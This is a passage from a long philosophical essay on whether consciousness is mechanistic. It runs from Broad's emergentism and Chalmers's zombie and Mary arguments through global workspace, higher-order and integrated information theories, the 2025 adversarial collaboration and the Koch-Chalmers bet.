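where each term is the force that one other body would exert if it were the only one there. Even the physics of 1925 fell short of the ideal, since it needed both protons and electrons. Biologists who call themselves mechanists claim less than this. They hold that someone could in theory deduce everything a living body does from its structure and from the laws its materials obey outside living things.

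Broad distinguished three types of theory that might explain why living things behave differently from non-living ones. In one type, living things contain a special component, such as Driesch's entelechy. Chemists give a similar explanation when they say that silver chloride differs from table salt because it contains silver instead of sodium. But chemists can isolate silver and move it from one compound to another, whereas nobody can revive a corpse by transferring an entelechy to it from a living man. Broad therefore found this type of theory very unsatisfactory, though not impossible, and thought that only the other two deserved serious consideration.

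Another possibility is that living things are like clocks. Someone who had never seen a clock could predict what one would do from its construction and the general behaviour of springs and wheels. The remaining possibility is emergence, the view that living things have the same kinds of parts as other things, but that nobody could deduce the behaviour of the whole even from complete knowledge of how those parts behave alone or in other wholes. Broad suspected that many people had accepted entelechies only because they had overlooked emergence.

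His case for taking emergence seriously depends on the claim that to predict what a whole will do, we need to know both what each part does separately and how the separate effects combine. If one tap delivers three litres a minute and another delivers four, the two together may deliver less than seven because they share a supply pipe. Physicists had found a rule for combining forces and had checked it on very different systems, but chemists in 1925 had no such rule for combining elements. A chemist who knew everything about silver, about chlorine, and about all their other compounds would still have had to examine silver chloride to learn its properties.

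The law that gives silver chloride its properties might therefore be basic, with no deeper law behind it. Broad called laws of this kind, which link one level of organisation to the next, *trans-ordinal*. He thought some might apply to living bodies too. The power to reproduce might depend on one, for example, while much of what the heart does might follow from its structure and ordinary physics. He saw nothing mysterious in such laws, since scientists could use them to make predictions and design experiments. They differ from other laws only in that nobody could discover one before observing an example of the whole it concerns.

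### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

To separate what is impossible from what is merely too hard for people, Broad imagined a mathematical archangel who could do any calculation and see the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine to form ammonia, that each molecule has one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms, and that ammonia is a gas that dissolves readily in water. It could also predict what ammonia would do to the lining of a person's nose and the nerves behind it.

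But Broad argued that the archangel could not predict how ammonia would smell, or that it would smell of anything, without smelling it or hearing about it from someone who had. So even if every fact about the behaviour of matter followed from a few general laws, further laws would have to connect physical events with smells, colours and sounds. He called these laws *trans-physical* and thought they must be emergent.

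He supported this by comparing colours with motions. We can describe a motion that nobody has ever seen by giving its direction and speed, but he thought nobody could form the idea of sky-blue by reflecting on other colours. David Hume, however, had argued in 1739 that someone who had seen every other shade of blue could imagine a missing one. Hume may have been right, but his example does not apply to the archangel, who has no colours or smells to start from.

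Researchers can now predict many smells from chemical structure. In 2023 a team published a neural network trained on about 5,000 molecules, each labelled with people's descriptions of its smell. For slightly more than half of the new molecules tested, the network's prediction was closer to a panel's average description than the typical panellist's was. Broad would have expected this, since the network depended on people who had already smelled things. The result shows that smells vary with structure in a lawlike way, which property dualists also believe.

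### How quantum mechanics changed the chemistry

Broad's chapter appeared just before physicists supplied the general rule that chemistry had lacked. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bond. Hendry, in *The Physicists, the Chemists and the Pragmatics of Explanation*, quotes Paul Dirac's confident claim in 1929 that physicists now knew the physical laws underlying "the whole of chemistry". Dirac thought the remaining difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve, which would not be a difficulty for Broad's archangel.

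The equation for a molecule includes a term for the motion of each nucleus and electron, and a term for the electrical energy of each pair,

*kq*₁*q*₂/*r*,

where the symbols mean the same as in Coulomb's law. No term is special to silver chloride or ammonia. With computers, chemists can now calculate that an ammonia molecule is a shallow pyramid with angles of about 107 degrees between its bonds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry* quotes the philosopher Brian McLaughlin's conclusion that "there are no fundamental chemical forces".

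Some philosophers of chemistry think this goes too far. Eric Scerri points out that chemists solve the equation only with approximations, some of which rely on experimental results. This is a good reason for chemists to keep doing experiments, but an archangel would not need the approximations.

Robin Hendry's objection is more serious. Broad had mentioned acetone and propionaldehyde, which behave differently although a molecule of each has three carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. They have the same nuclei and electrons, so the full equation is the same for both. Hendry argues that chemists have to add each molecule's structure themselves, and that this structure is strongly emergent and constrains how the parts move. *Open questions on emergence in chemistry* (Seifert, 2022) notes that strong emergence is the main kind philosophers have defended for chemistry.

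Part of the answer to Hendry is that general laws never determine an arrangement by themselves. The law of gravity, for example, does not determine how many planets the sun has. When chemists calculate the energy of each possible arrangement of these ten nuclei, they find that acetone and propionaldehyde are two separate stable arrangements. Hendry also argues that exact solutions of the equation have a symmetry that real molecules lack. But a similar puzzle arises for every quantum system, since physicists disagree about how anything comes to have a definite position. Seifert and Alexander Franklin have argued that the two problems are the same. If they are right, molecules give no special support to emergent laws of chemistry.

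McLaughlin thought quantum mechanics also caused philosophers to abandon emergence. Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, argue that philosophical criticism was responsible, and that many people at the time thought the new physics favoured emergence. Niels Bohr, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote that biologists should treat life as "an elementary fact that cannot be explained". His opinion reflects the mood of the 1930s, but biochemists have since explained much of what he thought they would have to take for granted.

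Quantum mechanics does not help the archangel deduce the smell. It gives a better account of how electrons move and molecules bond, and from this the archangel could deduce more about noses and nerves, but Broad had already granted that the archangel could deduce all of that. He was cautious about chemistry because apparent emergence there might only reflect ignorance of how atoms work or a lack of mathematical skill, but he thought neither could explain the difficulty about smell.

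### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers now call Broad's kind of emergence "strong." Chalmers calls a feature strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent if those truths are only unexpected. *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem* describes Mark Bedau's stricter account of weak emergence, in which people can predict a feature only by simulating every step that leads to it.

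The standard example of weak emergence comes from the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It uses a grid of squares, each either live or dead. At every step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square becomes live if exactly three are. All other squares are dead at the next step. One pattern of five live squares, the glider, reappears every four steps one square further along a diagonal, so it seems to move across the grid. The rules contain nothing about gliders or movement, but anyone can deduce the glider's whole path from them by hand.

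If Broad was right that an archangel who knew the microscopic structure of ammonia could not predict its smell, then the smell is an example of strong emergence. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a being who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce everything else, including the facts of biology and economics.

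Strong emergence adds no soul or life force. A strong emergentist can believe that a person consists entirely of atoms and that anyone with the same atoms in the same arrangement would have the same experiences. The view is still non-mechanistic because it requires laws that are not general. A law that links a pattern of brain activity to a smell does not apply to stones, and it does not follow from any law that does. Strong emergentists therefore differ little from property dualists about experience, and Smart's complaint about complicated basic laws applies to both.

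A strongly emergent feature might also affect the parts it emerges from. *How causal is “circular causality”?* distinguishes this from ordinary cases in which something large affects something small, as when a stone breaks a window and disrupts molecular bonds in the glass. If an emergent experience could alter the neurons that produced it, the brain would sometimes behave in ways we would not expect from its physical state, and the evidence for causal closure would count against this. If the experience could not alter them, the emergentist would be an epiphenomenalist about experience and would have to explain how people can remember their pains.

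### Why physics might leave experience out

Broad relied on the reader to agree that the archangel would be at a loss, and Chalmers tries to explain why. Physicists describe an electron by its mass, charge and spin, and they define each of these by what it does. Charge is whatever makes particles attract and repel each other in certain ways. Physical descriptions, like the chemists' explanation of why ice keeps its shape, concern only structure and dynamics. From such a description we can deduce more facts about structure and dynamics, such as how a glacier flows or how a neuron fires, but it is hard to see how we could ever deduce any other kind of fact.

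Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, presents this as an argument in three steps:

1. Physical accounts explain at most structure and function, where a thing's function is the role it plays in causing behaviour.
2. Explaining structure and function is not enough to explain consciousness.
3. So no physical account can explain consciousness.

To conclude that consciousness is not physical, he adds the premise that whatever cannot be physically explained is not itself physical.

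Experience has some structure of its own. Gertler describes looking at a blue mug of steaming coffee, where wisps of white drift above a still patch of blue. A physicalist could hope to match this arrangement to one in the brain. But in her view, that would not explain why the patch looks blue in the way it does. Joseph Levine named this problem the "explanatory gap" in 1983.

A technical objection shows how hard it is to say precisely what counts as structure. Roelofs, in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, explains that Chalmers counts truths about space as structural but defines spatial words partly by the experiences that space causes. Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers argue that Chalmers's premise would then be false, because some truths about consciousness would follow trivially from structural truths. Roelofs thinks a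 small and reasonable change to the premise avoids this. The main disagreement is about the second step and the added premise, and two thought experiments are relevant to them.

### Zombies and Mary

In philosophy a zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experience. It has the same brain, winces when it stubs its toe and complains of the pain, but nothing hurts. Let *P* be the complete physical truth about the world, and let *Q* be some truth about experience, such as that a certain person is in pain. Chalmers then argues as follows:

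1. It is conceivable that *P* is true and *Q* is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

"Conceivable" means that careful thought reveals no contradiction. "Possible" means that the world could have been that way, perhaps with different laws of nature. Chalmers does not believe that zombies exist, or that they could exist under the actual laws. Physicalism is still at risk, because it requires that *P* guarantees *Q* in every possible world. If all the physics could have existed without any pain, then pain is something in addition to the physics.

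In 1982, Frank Jackson published a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. If that is a new fact, then some facts about colour vision are not physical.

Knut Nordby, a Norwegian researcher who studied the physiology of colour vision, was a real scientist in a similar position. He had no working cones, the cells in the eye that colour vision needs, and he wrote in 1990 that his theoretical knowledge did not help him understand what colours are really like. Nordby did not know every physical fact, so a physicalist can say that he might have worked this out with more knowledge. But nobody can suggest which missing fact about light or nerves would have enabled him to do so.

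Both arguments move from what we cannot deduce to a claim about what exists. But *P* might guarantee *Q* even if nobody could see why. *The philosophical complaint against emergence* expresses a similar doubt about Broad's theory, which seems coherent but may not describe a way the world could really be. Physicalists therefore have two broad options. They can accept a gap in our understanding but deny one in the world, or they can deny that there is any gap.

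### The reply that identities need no explanation

Physicalists who follow Smart say that pain is identical to a certain brain process. If so, there is no link between the two to explain, any more than there is between Bill Sikes and the burglar if Bill Sikes is the burglar. Zombies would be impossible, just as water without H₂O is impossible, even though people who know no chemistry can imagine it. And when Mary sees red, she would be learning a new way to think of a fact she already knew.

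This reply has to assume the identity from the start. Chalmers points out that we do not have to assume that water is H₂O, because someone who knew every physical fact could work out which substance fills the rivers, freezes in winter and dissolves salt. But nobody could work out in this way that a brain process is a pain. Physicalists have to accept the link without deriving it from anything deeper, as physicists accept a basic law. Chalmers calls this "more akin to theft than to honest toil", because it calls something an identity when it looks like a basic law.

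Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker dispute the contrast, arguing that even the facts about water do not follow from physics by reasoning alone. If they are right, the identity of pain with a brain process is less unusual than Chalmers thinks. But learning the physics and chemistry leaves nobody puzzled about how H₂O could be wet, while most people who study the brain are still puzzled about how its activity could be painful.

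Saul Kripke raised another difficulty for the comparison. When we seem to imagine water that is not H₂O, we are really imagining a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. When we seem to imagine pain occurring without the brain process, we cannot explain it away in the same way, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain.

If this reply is right, physical facts guarantee experience, but the archangel still could not deduce it. Experience would then be strongly emergent by Chalmers's definition, which concerns what can be deduced, even though it would need no special laws. The mechanistic view could still be true, since it requires only that experience results from physical parts and general laws. But mechanists who rely on this reply can no longer promise to explain pain the way biologists explained digestion.

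### The reply that the gap is in our concepts

Some physicalists try to explain why these identities seem so strange. Brian Loar and David Papineau, among others, argue that people have two very different concepts of the same brain process. One comes from instruments and theories. The other comes from having the experience, and lets a person recognise it again without describing it. Because the second concept contains no description, nobody can derive it from the first by reasoning. On this account, Mary lacked only a concept, since her physical knowledge already covered the brain process it refers to.

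A shopper with a perfect map of a shopping centre is in a position like Mary's. The map shows every shop and corridor, but the shopper cannot deduce from it where she is standing. When she finds out, she learns something new, even though the map left out no part of the centre. The comparison is imperfect, because the shopper learns only where she is, whereas Mary seems to learn what an experience is like. But it shows that someone can have a complete description of the world and still have something to learn.

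This is the most promising reply because it implies that the gap would exist even if physicalism were true. Purely physical creatures with these two kinds of concept would find consciousness just as puzzling as we do. Our puzzlement is therefore weak evidence for dualism, since we should expect it on either view.

Chalmers later answered with a dilemma. If a physicalist describes the special concepts in purely physical terms, a zombie would have them too, so they could not explain how we know what red looks like, since a zombie does not know this. If the description mentions experience, physics does not explain why people have these concepts, and a gap remains. Physicalists such as Papineau can reply that the first half of the dilemma assumes what is in dispute, because if they are right, anything with our physical make-up would also have our experiences. This is a fair defence of the claim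 that physicalism could be true. It does not explain why one brain process hurts and another smells of ammonia, so physicalists who adopt it have to accept that some reasonable questions will never have a satisfying answer.

### The reply that the problem is an illusion

Other physicalists deny that there is anything left to explain after neuroscientists have explained what the brain does. David Lewis argued that when Mary sees red, she gains only abilities, such as recognising, remembering and imagining it, like someone who learns to ride a bicycle. Mary surely gains these abilities, but she could also wonder whether red looks the same to her sister, and this seems to be a question about a fact.

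The boldest version is illusionism, a name that Keith Frankish popularised in 2016 for a position close to Daniel Dennett's. Illusionists accept that people see, feel pain and enjoy things. They deny that these states have the private, indescribable qualities that make them seem impossible to explain. On their account, the brain monitors its own activity only roughly, so a very complicated process seems to the person to be a simple quality. Experiences can keep seeming non-physical even after we learn that they are physical, they say, just as two lines of equal length can still look unequal after we measure them.

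If illusionism is true, there is no explanatory gap and no case for psychophysical laws. Scientists would only need to explain why people believe and say they have these qualities, and beliefs and speech are the kind of thing that mechanisms can explain. Illusionism also fits Occam's razor better than Smart's theory does, because it does not have to include the qualities in its account of the world.

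Toothache illustrates the difficulty with illusionism, because the person appears to know that there is a feeling, whatever else may be in doubt. A common objection is that an illusion of pain would itself hurt. Illusionists answer that the illusion is a mistaken belief about a brain state and need not have any special quality of its own. This answer is consistent, but few people find it believable when they are in pain. Broad (1925), in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, called strict behaviourism "silly", meaning that clever people could defend it in their work but could not live by it. The charge is less fair to illusionists, who can still say that a toothache is awful and seek treatment for it.

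A common argument for views of this kind is that we need not posit felt qualities because behaviour can be explained without them. Chalmers objects that this assumes only behaviour needs explaining. He accepts that a full explanation of why people talk about consciousness might remove an outsider's reason to believe in it, but he thinks each person would still have a reason from their own case. The illusionist has to show that this first-person evidence is mistaken. People do make mistakes about their own experience, and are often wrong about how much they can see clearly at the edge of their vision, but being wrong about the details of an experience is different from being wrong about whether it has any felt quality.

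### Self-awareness, love and meaning

Even filing cabinets and decks of cards have properties that their parts lack, as Chalmers notes. Critics of mechanism often argue that no collection of neurons could love someone because no single neuron can, but the same reasoning would imply that no clock can show the time, since none of its wheels can. The fact that love belongs to the whole person is therefore compatible with weak emergence. We need to separate what higher-order experiences do from how they feel to see whether they raise any special difficulty.

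Much of self-awareness consists of things people do, such as recognising themselves in mirrors, noticing their own mistakes and judging how sure they are of an answer. People can also tell movements they make from movements that happen to them, and researchers have a good idea of how. When a person moves, the brain predicts what the movement will feel like and weakens the sensations that match, which helps explain why it is hard to tickle yourself. A mechanism can make this comparison, but the comparison does not explain why the person experiences anything.

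Love also involves a great deal of activity. Someone in love pays attention to one person above others, remembers small things about them, wants to be near them and will make sacrifices for them. Biologists have studied a simpler kind of attachment in prairie voles, which form lasting pairs. For years the hormone oxytocin seemed essential to it, but in 2023 researchers reported that voles bred without the usual oxytocin receptor still formed pairs. The mechanism is evidently more complicated than they had thought, but the result is not evidence against there being one. But a dualist who thinks that physics leaves out the pain of a burn will think, for the same reason, that it leaves out the ache of missing someone.

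A sense of meaning includes the beliefs that one's life makes sense, has a direction and matters, and it affects what people plan and how they cope with misfortune. It also depends on the brain's chemistry. In a 2006 experiment, Roland Griffiths and colleagues gave 36 volunteers the drug psilocybin, and two months later 67% rated the session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. This is evidence that physical changes can produce a feeling of profound meaning, a claim that property dualists already accept. It does not show that such feelings are mistaken, just as coffee's effect on a mathematician does not show that the resulting proof is wrong.

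The felt side of these experiences therefore raises the same problem as simple pain, and a mechanist who could solve it for pain would have solved most of it for love. One difficulty may remain, because a complex experience seems to bring many things together for a single subject. William James pointed out in 1890 that if twelve men each think of one word of a sentence, nobody is aware of the whole sentence. A mechanist can reply that twelve separate men do not exchange signals as the parts of a brain do. Exchanging signals explains how a person can understand and answer the sentence. Whether it also explains why there is one experience of the whole sentence depends on whether explaining what a brain does is enough to explain what a person feels.

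## How much have mechanistic theories of consciousness explained?

Neuroscientists who study consciousness could succeed in three different ways. They could find the brain activity that accompanies an experience, such as a pattern that occurs whenever someone sees a face and at no other time. They could use that activity to predict what people will say and do. Or they could explain why the activity comes with any experience at all, which would close the explanatory gap. The first two can come without the third, as the history of the tides shows. Sailors knew that the highest tides come around the full and new moon, and harbour towns had tables for predicting high water, long before Newton explained why the moon moves the sea.

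### The global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later worked out how neurons might implement it. The theory starts from the observation that people are conscious of very little of what their brains are processing. Suppose a woman is reading in a noisy café when a waiter calls her name. According to the theory, this is what happens:

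1. Separate groups of neurons process the print, the music, the voices and the pressure of the chair, all at the same time and all unconsciously.
2. The resulting signals compete. Attention strengthens some of them, and a person's own name has an advantage because it usually matters.
3. If the signal for the name becomes strong enough, neurons with long-range connections, many of them in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, begin to excite one another. The signal suddenly grows, which Dehaene calls ignition.
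4. These neurons broadcast the name across the brain, so that the systems for memory, speech, planning and movement can all use it. The woman can look up, answer, and remember later that the waiter called.

According to the theory, the conscious experience of hearing the name is the brain's broadcast of the sound, not a further event that the broadcast causes.

In 2001 Dehaene and colleagues flashed words for 29 milliseconds each. When meaningless patterns came just before and after a word, people did not see it, and it activated mainly brain areas involved in vision and reading. When blank screens replaced the patterns, people saw the words, and activity spread to the parietal and prefrontal cortex.

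Some of that extra activity may come from preparing to report an experience, though, rather than from having it. When each eye is shown a different picture, people usually alternate between seeing one and the other, an effect called binocular rivalry. According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), research on this effect in 1996 so excited Francis Crick, who co-discovered DNA's structure, that he expected scientists to find the neural correlates of consciousness by the end of the century. When Stefan Frässle and colleagues tracked the switches in 2014 from people's eye movements and pupils, without asking for reports, much of the activity at the front of the brain disappeared.

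New Scientist (2018) reports a more basic doubt from Ned Block, who questions whether the theory explains experience itself or only describes when information is available for reasoning, speech and action. A functionalist can reply that being conscious is just having information available in this way. But a property dualist could accept every step in the café example and add that a psychophysical law links broadcasting to experience.

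### Higher-order theories

People can drive through traffic while thinking about something else and afterwards remember nothing of the road. Their visual systems must have represented the other cars, or they would have crashed. Higher-order theorists conclude that representing something is not enough for consciousness. A state becomes conscious only when the mind also represents itself as being in that state. (The name refers to one mental state being about another.)

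When someone looks at an apple, signals from the eyes produce a pattern of activity in the visual cortex that represents something red and round. This is a first-order representation, because it is about the apple. Another pattern, probably in the prefrontal cortex, then represents the first pattern, and the person becomes aware of seeing an apple.

Theorists disagree about what this additional pattern contains, as Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How ETHOS* (2025) explains. On "sparse" versions, the pattern only marks the visual signal as strong and reliable, and the redness and roundness stay in the visual system. On "rich" versions, the pattern repeats all the detail. Some theorists also think the pattern can be wrong. They say that if the visual cortex represented red but the higher-order state represented the person as seeing green, the person would experience green.

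Higher-order theories suit mechanists because a machine can monitor its own states. But if an engineer gave a robot a camera and a program that judged how reliable the camera's picture was, few people would conclude from this alone that the robot had experiences. A related objection is that thinking about a stone does not make the stone conscious, so it is unclear why representing a brain state should make that state conscious. Higher-order theorists answer that a conscious state is simply one that a person is aware of being in, and a stone is not a state that a person can be in. That is a reasonable account of the word "conscious", but it doesn't explain why being aware of a toothache should hurt.

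### Is integrated information theory mechanistic?

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory. As *Neural state reduction* notes, the theory begins with axioms about experience and uses them to work out what physical systems could support it. One axiom is that every experience is unified. Tononi infers that a conscious system must affect itself as a whole, in a way its parts could not separately.

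A quantity called phi measures this. Roughly, a theorist works out how strongly a system's present state constrains its own past and future, then finds the cut through the system that reduces this constraint least. Phi is the size of that reduction. A digital camera's sensor has millions of light detectors, but they do not affect one another, so cutting the sensor in half leaves the constraint unchanged and its phi is zero. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but New Scientist notes that it consists of modules that work largely independently. The theory therefore gives it a low phi, which fits the fact that a stroke can destroy the cerebellum without much affecting consciousness.

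Nobody can calculate phi for a whole brain, because there are too many ways to cut it in two. A system of *n* elements has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 such cuts, which is about half a million for 20 elements and more than 10²⁹ for 100. Supporters instead argue from anatomy that phi is probably highest in a "hot zone" towards the back of the cortex.

Phi depends only on physical parts and how they affect one another, so in that respect the theory is mechanistic. But it implies that two machines could behave identically while only one was conscious, because their internal connections differed. It also implies that a simple grid of logic gates could be highly conscious. Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* describes a 2023 open letter in which many experts called the theory false and unscientific.

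Whether the theory counts as mechanistic depends mostly on how we understand the link between phi and experience. Tononi treats an experience as identical to a structure of causes and effects, which resembles Smart's identity theory. A critic can say that the link is a psychophysical law, since nothing in physics implies that integrated systems feel anything. Tononi and some of his colleagues have also argued that only conscious systems exist in the fullest sense, which is closer to idealism than to mechanism.

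### The experiment in *Nature*

For years, supporters of each theory mostly tested it in their own laboratories. Yaron and colleagues found that an experimenter's choice of methods predicted which theory the experiment would support, whatever the results (cited in Mudrik, 2025). To avoid this, supporters of workspace theory and integrated information theory joined neutral researchers in an adversarial collaboration, in which rivals agree beforehand on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory.

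In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested 256 people. Of these, 120 had functional MRI scans, which track blood flow, 102 had magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons, and 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their brains. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which faced left, right or forwards and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to respond only to a few specific targets, so researchers could use the other pictures to look for brain activity that came from seeing a picture and not from deciding what to do about it. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

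| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry information about what people see? | Predicted that the prefrontal cortex does. It distinguished faces from objects, but carried almost no information about orientation and none about identity. | Predicted that the back of the cortex does, and that the prefrontal cortex adds nothing. The results agreed. |
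| What happens while a picture stays in view? | Predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appears and another when it disappears. The later burst was missing. | Predicted steady activity at the back. Some sites showed this, but information about orientation faded. |
| Which areas work in step? | Predicted a brief link between prefrontal and visual areas. It was absent on the agreed measure but present on an exploratory one. | Predicted a lasting link between visual areas. The researchers found only brief links. |

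The most serious failure for workspace theory was the missing burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappeared. When a blank screen replaces a face, the viewer's experience plainly changes, so the workspace should have updated. Yet none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted responses both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared. Insensitive equipment probably doesn't explain this, because prefrontal electrodes responded strongly when the same pictures appeared, and electrodes in visual areas responded when the pictures disappeared.

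The most serious failure for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony, since the theory holds that connections within the network determine what a person experiences. This result is less certain because only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The theory also has difficulty explaining why information about which way a face was pointing disappeared from the sustained signal after about half a second, even when the face stayed in view for about 1.5 seconds.

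Neither side has to give up its theory. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could move the workspace, or the region of highest phi, to a different part of the brain and keep the central idea. Participants also saw every picture clearly, so the experiment could show that a predicted pattern was missing, but not that a pattern it found made participants conscious of the picture. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the results reveal as much about the limits of brain measurement as about the theories.

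In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, who both took part in the study, question the two theories' shared assumption that waking experience is a continuous stream. If they are right, the search for whatever sustains a picture in consciousness from moment to moment may have started from a mistake.

The results also count against some rich versions of higher-order theories. These versions imply that the prefrontal cortex supplies the whole content of an experience, so it should carry information about the direction a face is pointing. Sparse versions allow that information to be only in the visual cortex, so the experiment does not count against them.

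### Newer tests

Biyu Jade He, Ned Block and colleagues have tested higher-order theories against a first-order theory, on which processing within the visual system is enough for visual experience. One experiment concerns the edge of vision, where people seem to see more colour than their visual cortex represents. Higher-order theorists think other brain areas must contribute the extra colour. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Predictions of First-Order and Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2025) quotes Block saying the effect is real. Biyu Jade He, the project's director, said the early results weakly supported higher-order theory but were inconclusive, and expected brain imaging to provide the best evidence.

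Another experiment uses pictures that change so slowly that many people fail to notice. Either these people never consciously saw the changing details, which would fit higher-order theories, or they saw them but did not compare them. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *An Adversarial Collaboration to Test Predictions of First-Order and Higher-Order Theories* reports that these people had one precise but fragile memory of the picture and a longer-lasting one that was too coarse to reveal the change. Both first-order and higher-order theories can accommodate this result.

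A separate project, ETHOS, compares higher-order theories with one another. In one planned experiment, researchers will use hypnotic suggestion to change what people experience, for example by making a red apple look green, and check whether the visual system still represents red. If it does, the higher-order state would seem to determine the experience even when it misrepresents what the visual system is representing.

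The most direct test of integrated information theory uses the blind spot, the small area of each eye's view for which it has no light detectors. According to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, the theory predicts that differences in the connections between neurons will distort the space a person sees even where the neurons are inactive. This prediction is bold because most theories hold that an inactive neuron contributes nothing to experience. The same project includes two rival theories, which explain perception as the brain's prediction of its sensory signals.

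*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the *Nature* study's two theories on monkeys and mice. Researchers can record from individual neurons far more freely in animals than in people, although an animal cannot say what it saw.

### The bet between Koch and Chalmers

In 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet David Chalmers a case of fine wine that someone would discover a specific signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Both men later forgot the precise terms, but the journalist Per Snaprud, who had interviewed Chalmers a few hours after the bet, found the recording and described it in New Scientist. On the tape, Chalmers says the signature had to be "a small set of neurons characterised by a small list of intrinsic properties", probably fewer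 than ten. An intrinsic property might be a neuron's firing pattern or the genes it uses.

Koch had reasons for optimism, but his candidates for the neural basis of consciousness did badly. He and Crick had favoured the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex, for a time. In 2014 doctors reported that stimulating it made a woman stare blankly until the stimulation stopped, but another patient remained fully conscious after a disease destroyed his claustrum. By 2018 Koch supported integrated information theory and proposed the hot zone instead. Chalmers objected that phi belongs to a network, not to particular neurons.

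Koch conceded the bet in June 2023 at a meeting in New York, where researchers also presented early results from the adversarial collaboration. According to an account in *Science* quoted on Leiter Reports (2023), he accepted that the neural correlates remained unclear and gave Chalmers a bottle of 1978 Madeira on stage. He then offered to repeat it for another 25 years, and Chalmers accepted.

Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* states the bet's terms more loosely, as the discovery of a "clear" neural pattern underlying consciousness. Koch would have lost on those terms too, because the experts did not agree on any pattern.

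The outcome shows that neuroscientists had been too confident about how quickly they would find the correlates, but not that consciousness is non-mechanistic. A traffic jam is entirely the result of cars and drivers, yet no small set of cars with special engines makes it a jam. Consciousness might similarly depend on how many ordinary neurons interact with each other. Chalmers could also have kept his dualism if Koch had won, because, as he told Snaprud, "there is a difference between finding a correlate and finding an explanation".

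### Correlates, predictions and explanations

Researchers have made the most progress in detecting whether a person is conscious at all. One method is to send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the electrical response is. In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues found that a single threshold of complexity separated conscious from unconscious states in all 150 people they used as a benchmark, including people who were dreaming or under anaesthetics. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his team asked a woman in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis, and her brain responded as healthy people's brains do. In 2024 an international group tested 241 brain-injured patients who showed no visible response to commands, and found brain responses to the commands in 60.

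Neuroscientists still do not know which brain activity matters for consciousness. Workspace theorists emphasise the front of the cortex, while Tononi's supporters emphasise the back. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, reports that two neuroscientists now favour the brainstem, partly because stimulating the cortex can make people see light or hear sounds but almost never causes pain.

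Predictions from brain activity work well in narrow cases. Ferrante and colleagues used electrodes at the back of the brain to tell whether someone was looking at a face or an object, and they were right more than 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In experiments with briefly flashed words, researchers can often tell from brain activity whether a person will report seeing one. But nobody can predict from a brain scan how someone will describe a piece of music they have never heard.

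The large number of theories suggests that the field has settled little. A survey in 2021 counted 29, according to The New York Times (2025). Monash Lens reports counts of 22 from 2022 and over 200 from 2024, though the 2024 list includes dualist and idealist theories. Adversarial collaborations are unlikely to reduce the number quickly. Twenty-nine theories make 406 pairs, and the study in *Nature* took about seven years to compare one pair. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* adds that scientists normally revise a theory when the evidence goes against it, so even a clear failure may not eliminate it.

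Owen and Melvyn Goodale argued in *Neuron* in October 2026 that grand theories of consciousness have not proved useful enough. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, quotes their complaint that "Negative findings become 'implementation problems'". Owen and Goodale point out that Owen's work with vegetative patients came from a practical clinical question and did not depend on any of these theories. Their criticism of the theories is fair, but it is not evidence against mechanism itself, because the experiments they prefer also look for physical processes in the brain.

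None of this work has produced an agreed explanation of why there is experience at all. Workspace theory offers a mechanism for making information widely available, and higher-order theories offer one for monitoring perception. If functionalists or illusionists are right, a correct and complete theory of this kind would leave nothing further to explain. If both are wrong, it would predict experience accurately without explaining why it exists. Mechanists who expect a fuller explanation are relying on future science, a position Karl Popper called promissory materialism. When Snaprud asked in 2018 whether consciousness might be too great a mystery for the human mind, Koch said no. Chalmers guessed that a fundamental theory would take another 100 or 200 years.

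## Does the razor favour mechanism over every rival?

Neuroscientists have no agreed explanation of experience, so mechanists still rely partly on the claim that their view is the simplest. Smart made this claim against dualists, who believe in two basic kinds of thing or property. But idealists, panpsychists and neutral monists also believe in only one basic kind, and some of them use Occam's razor against physicalism.

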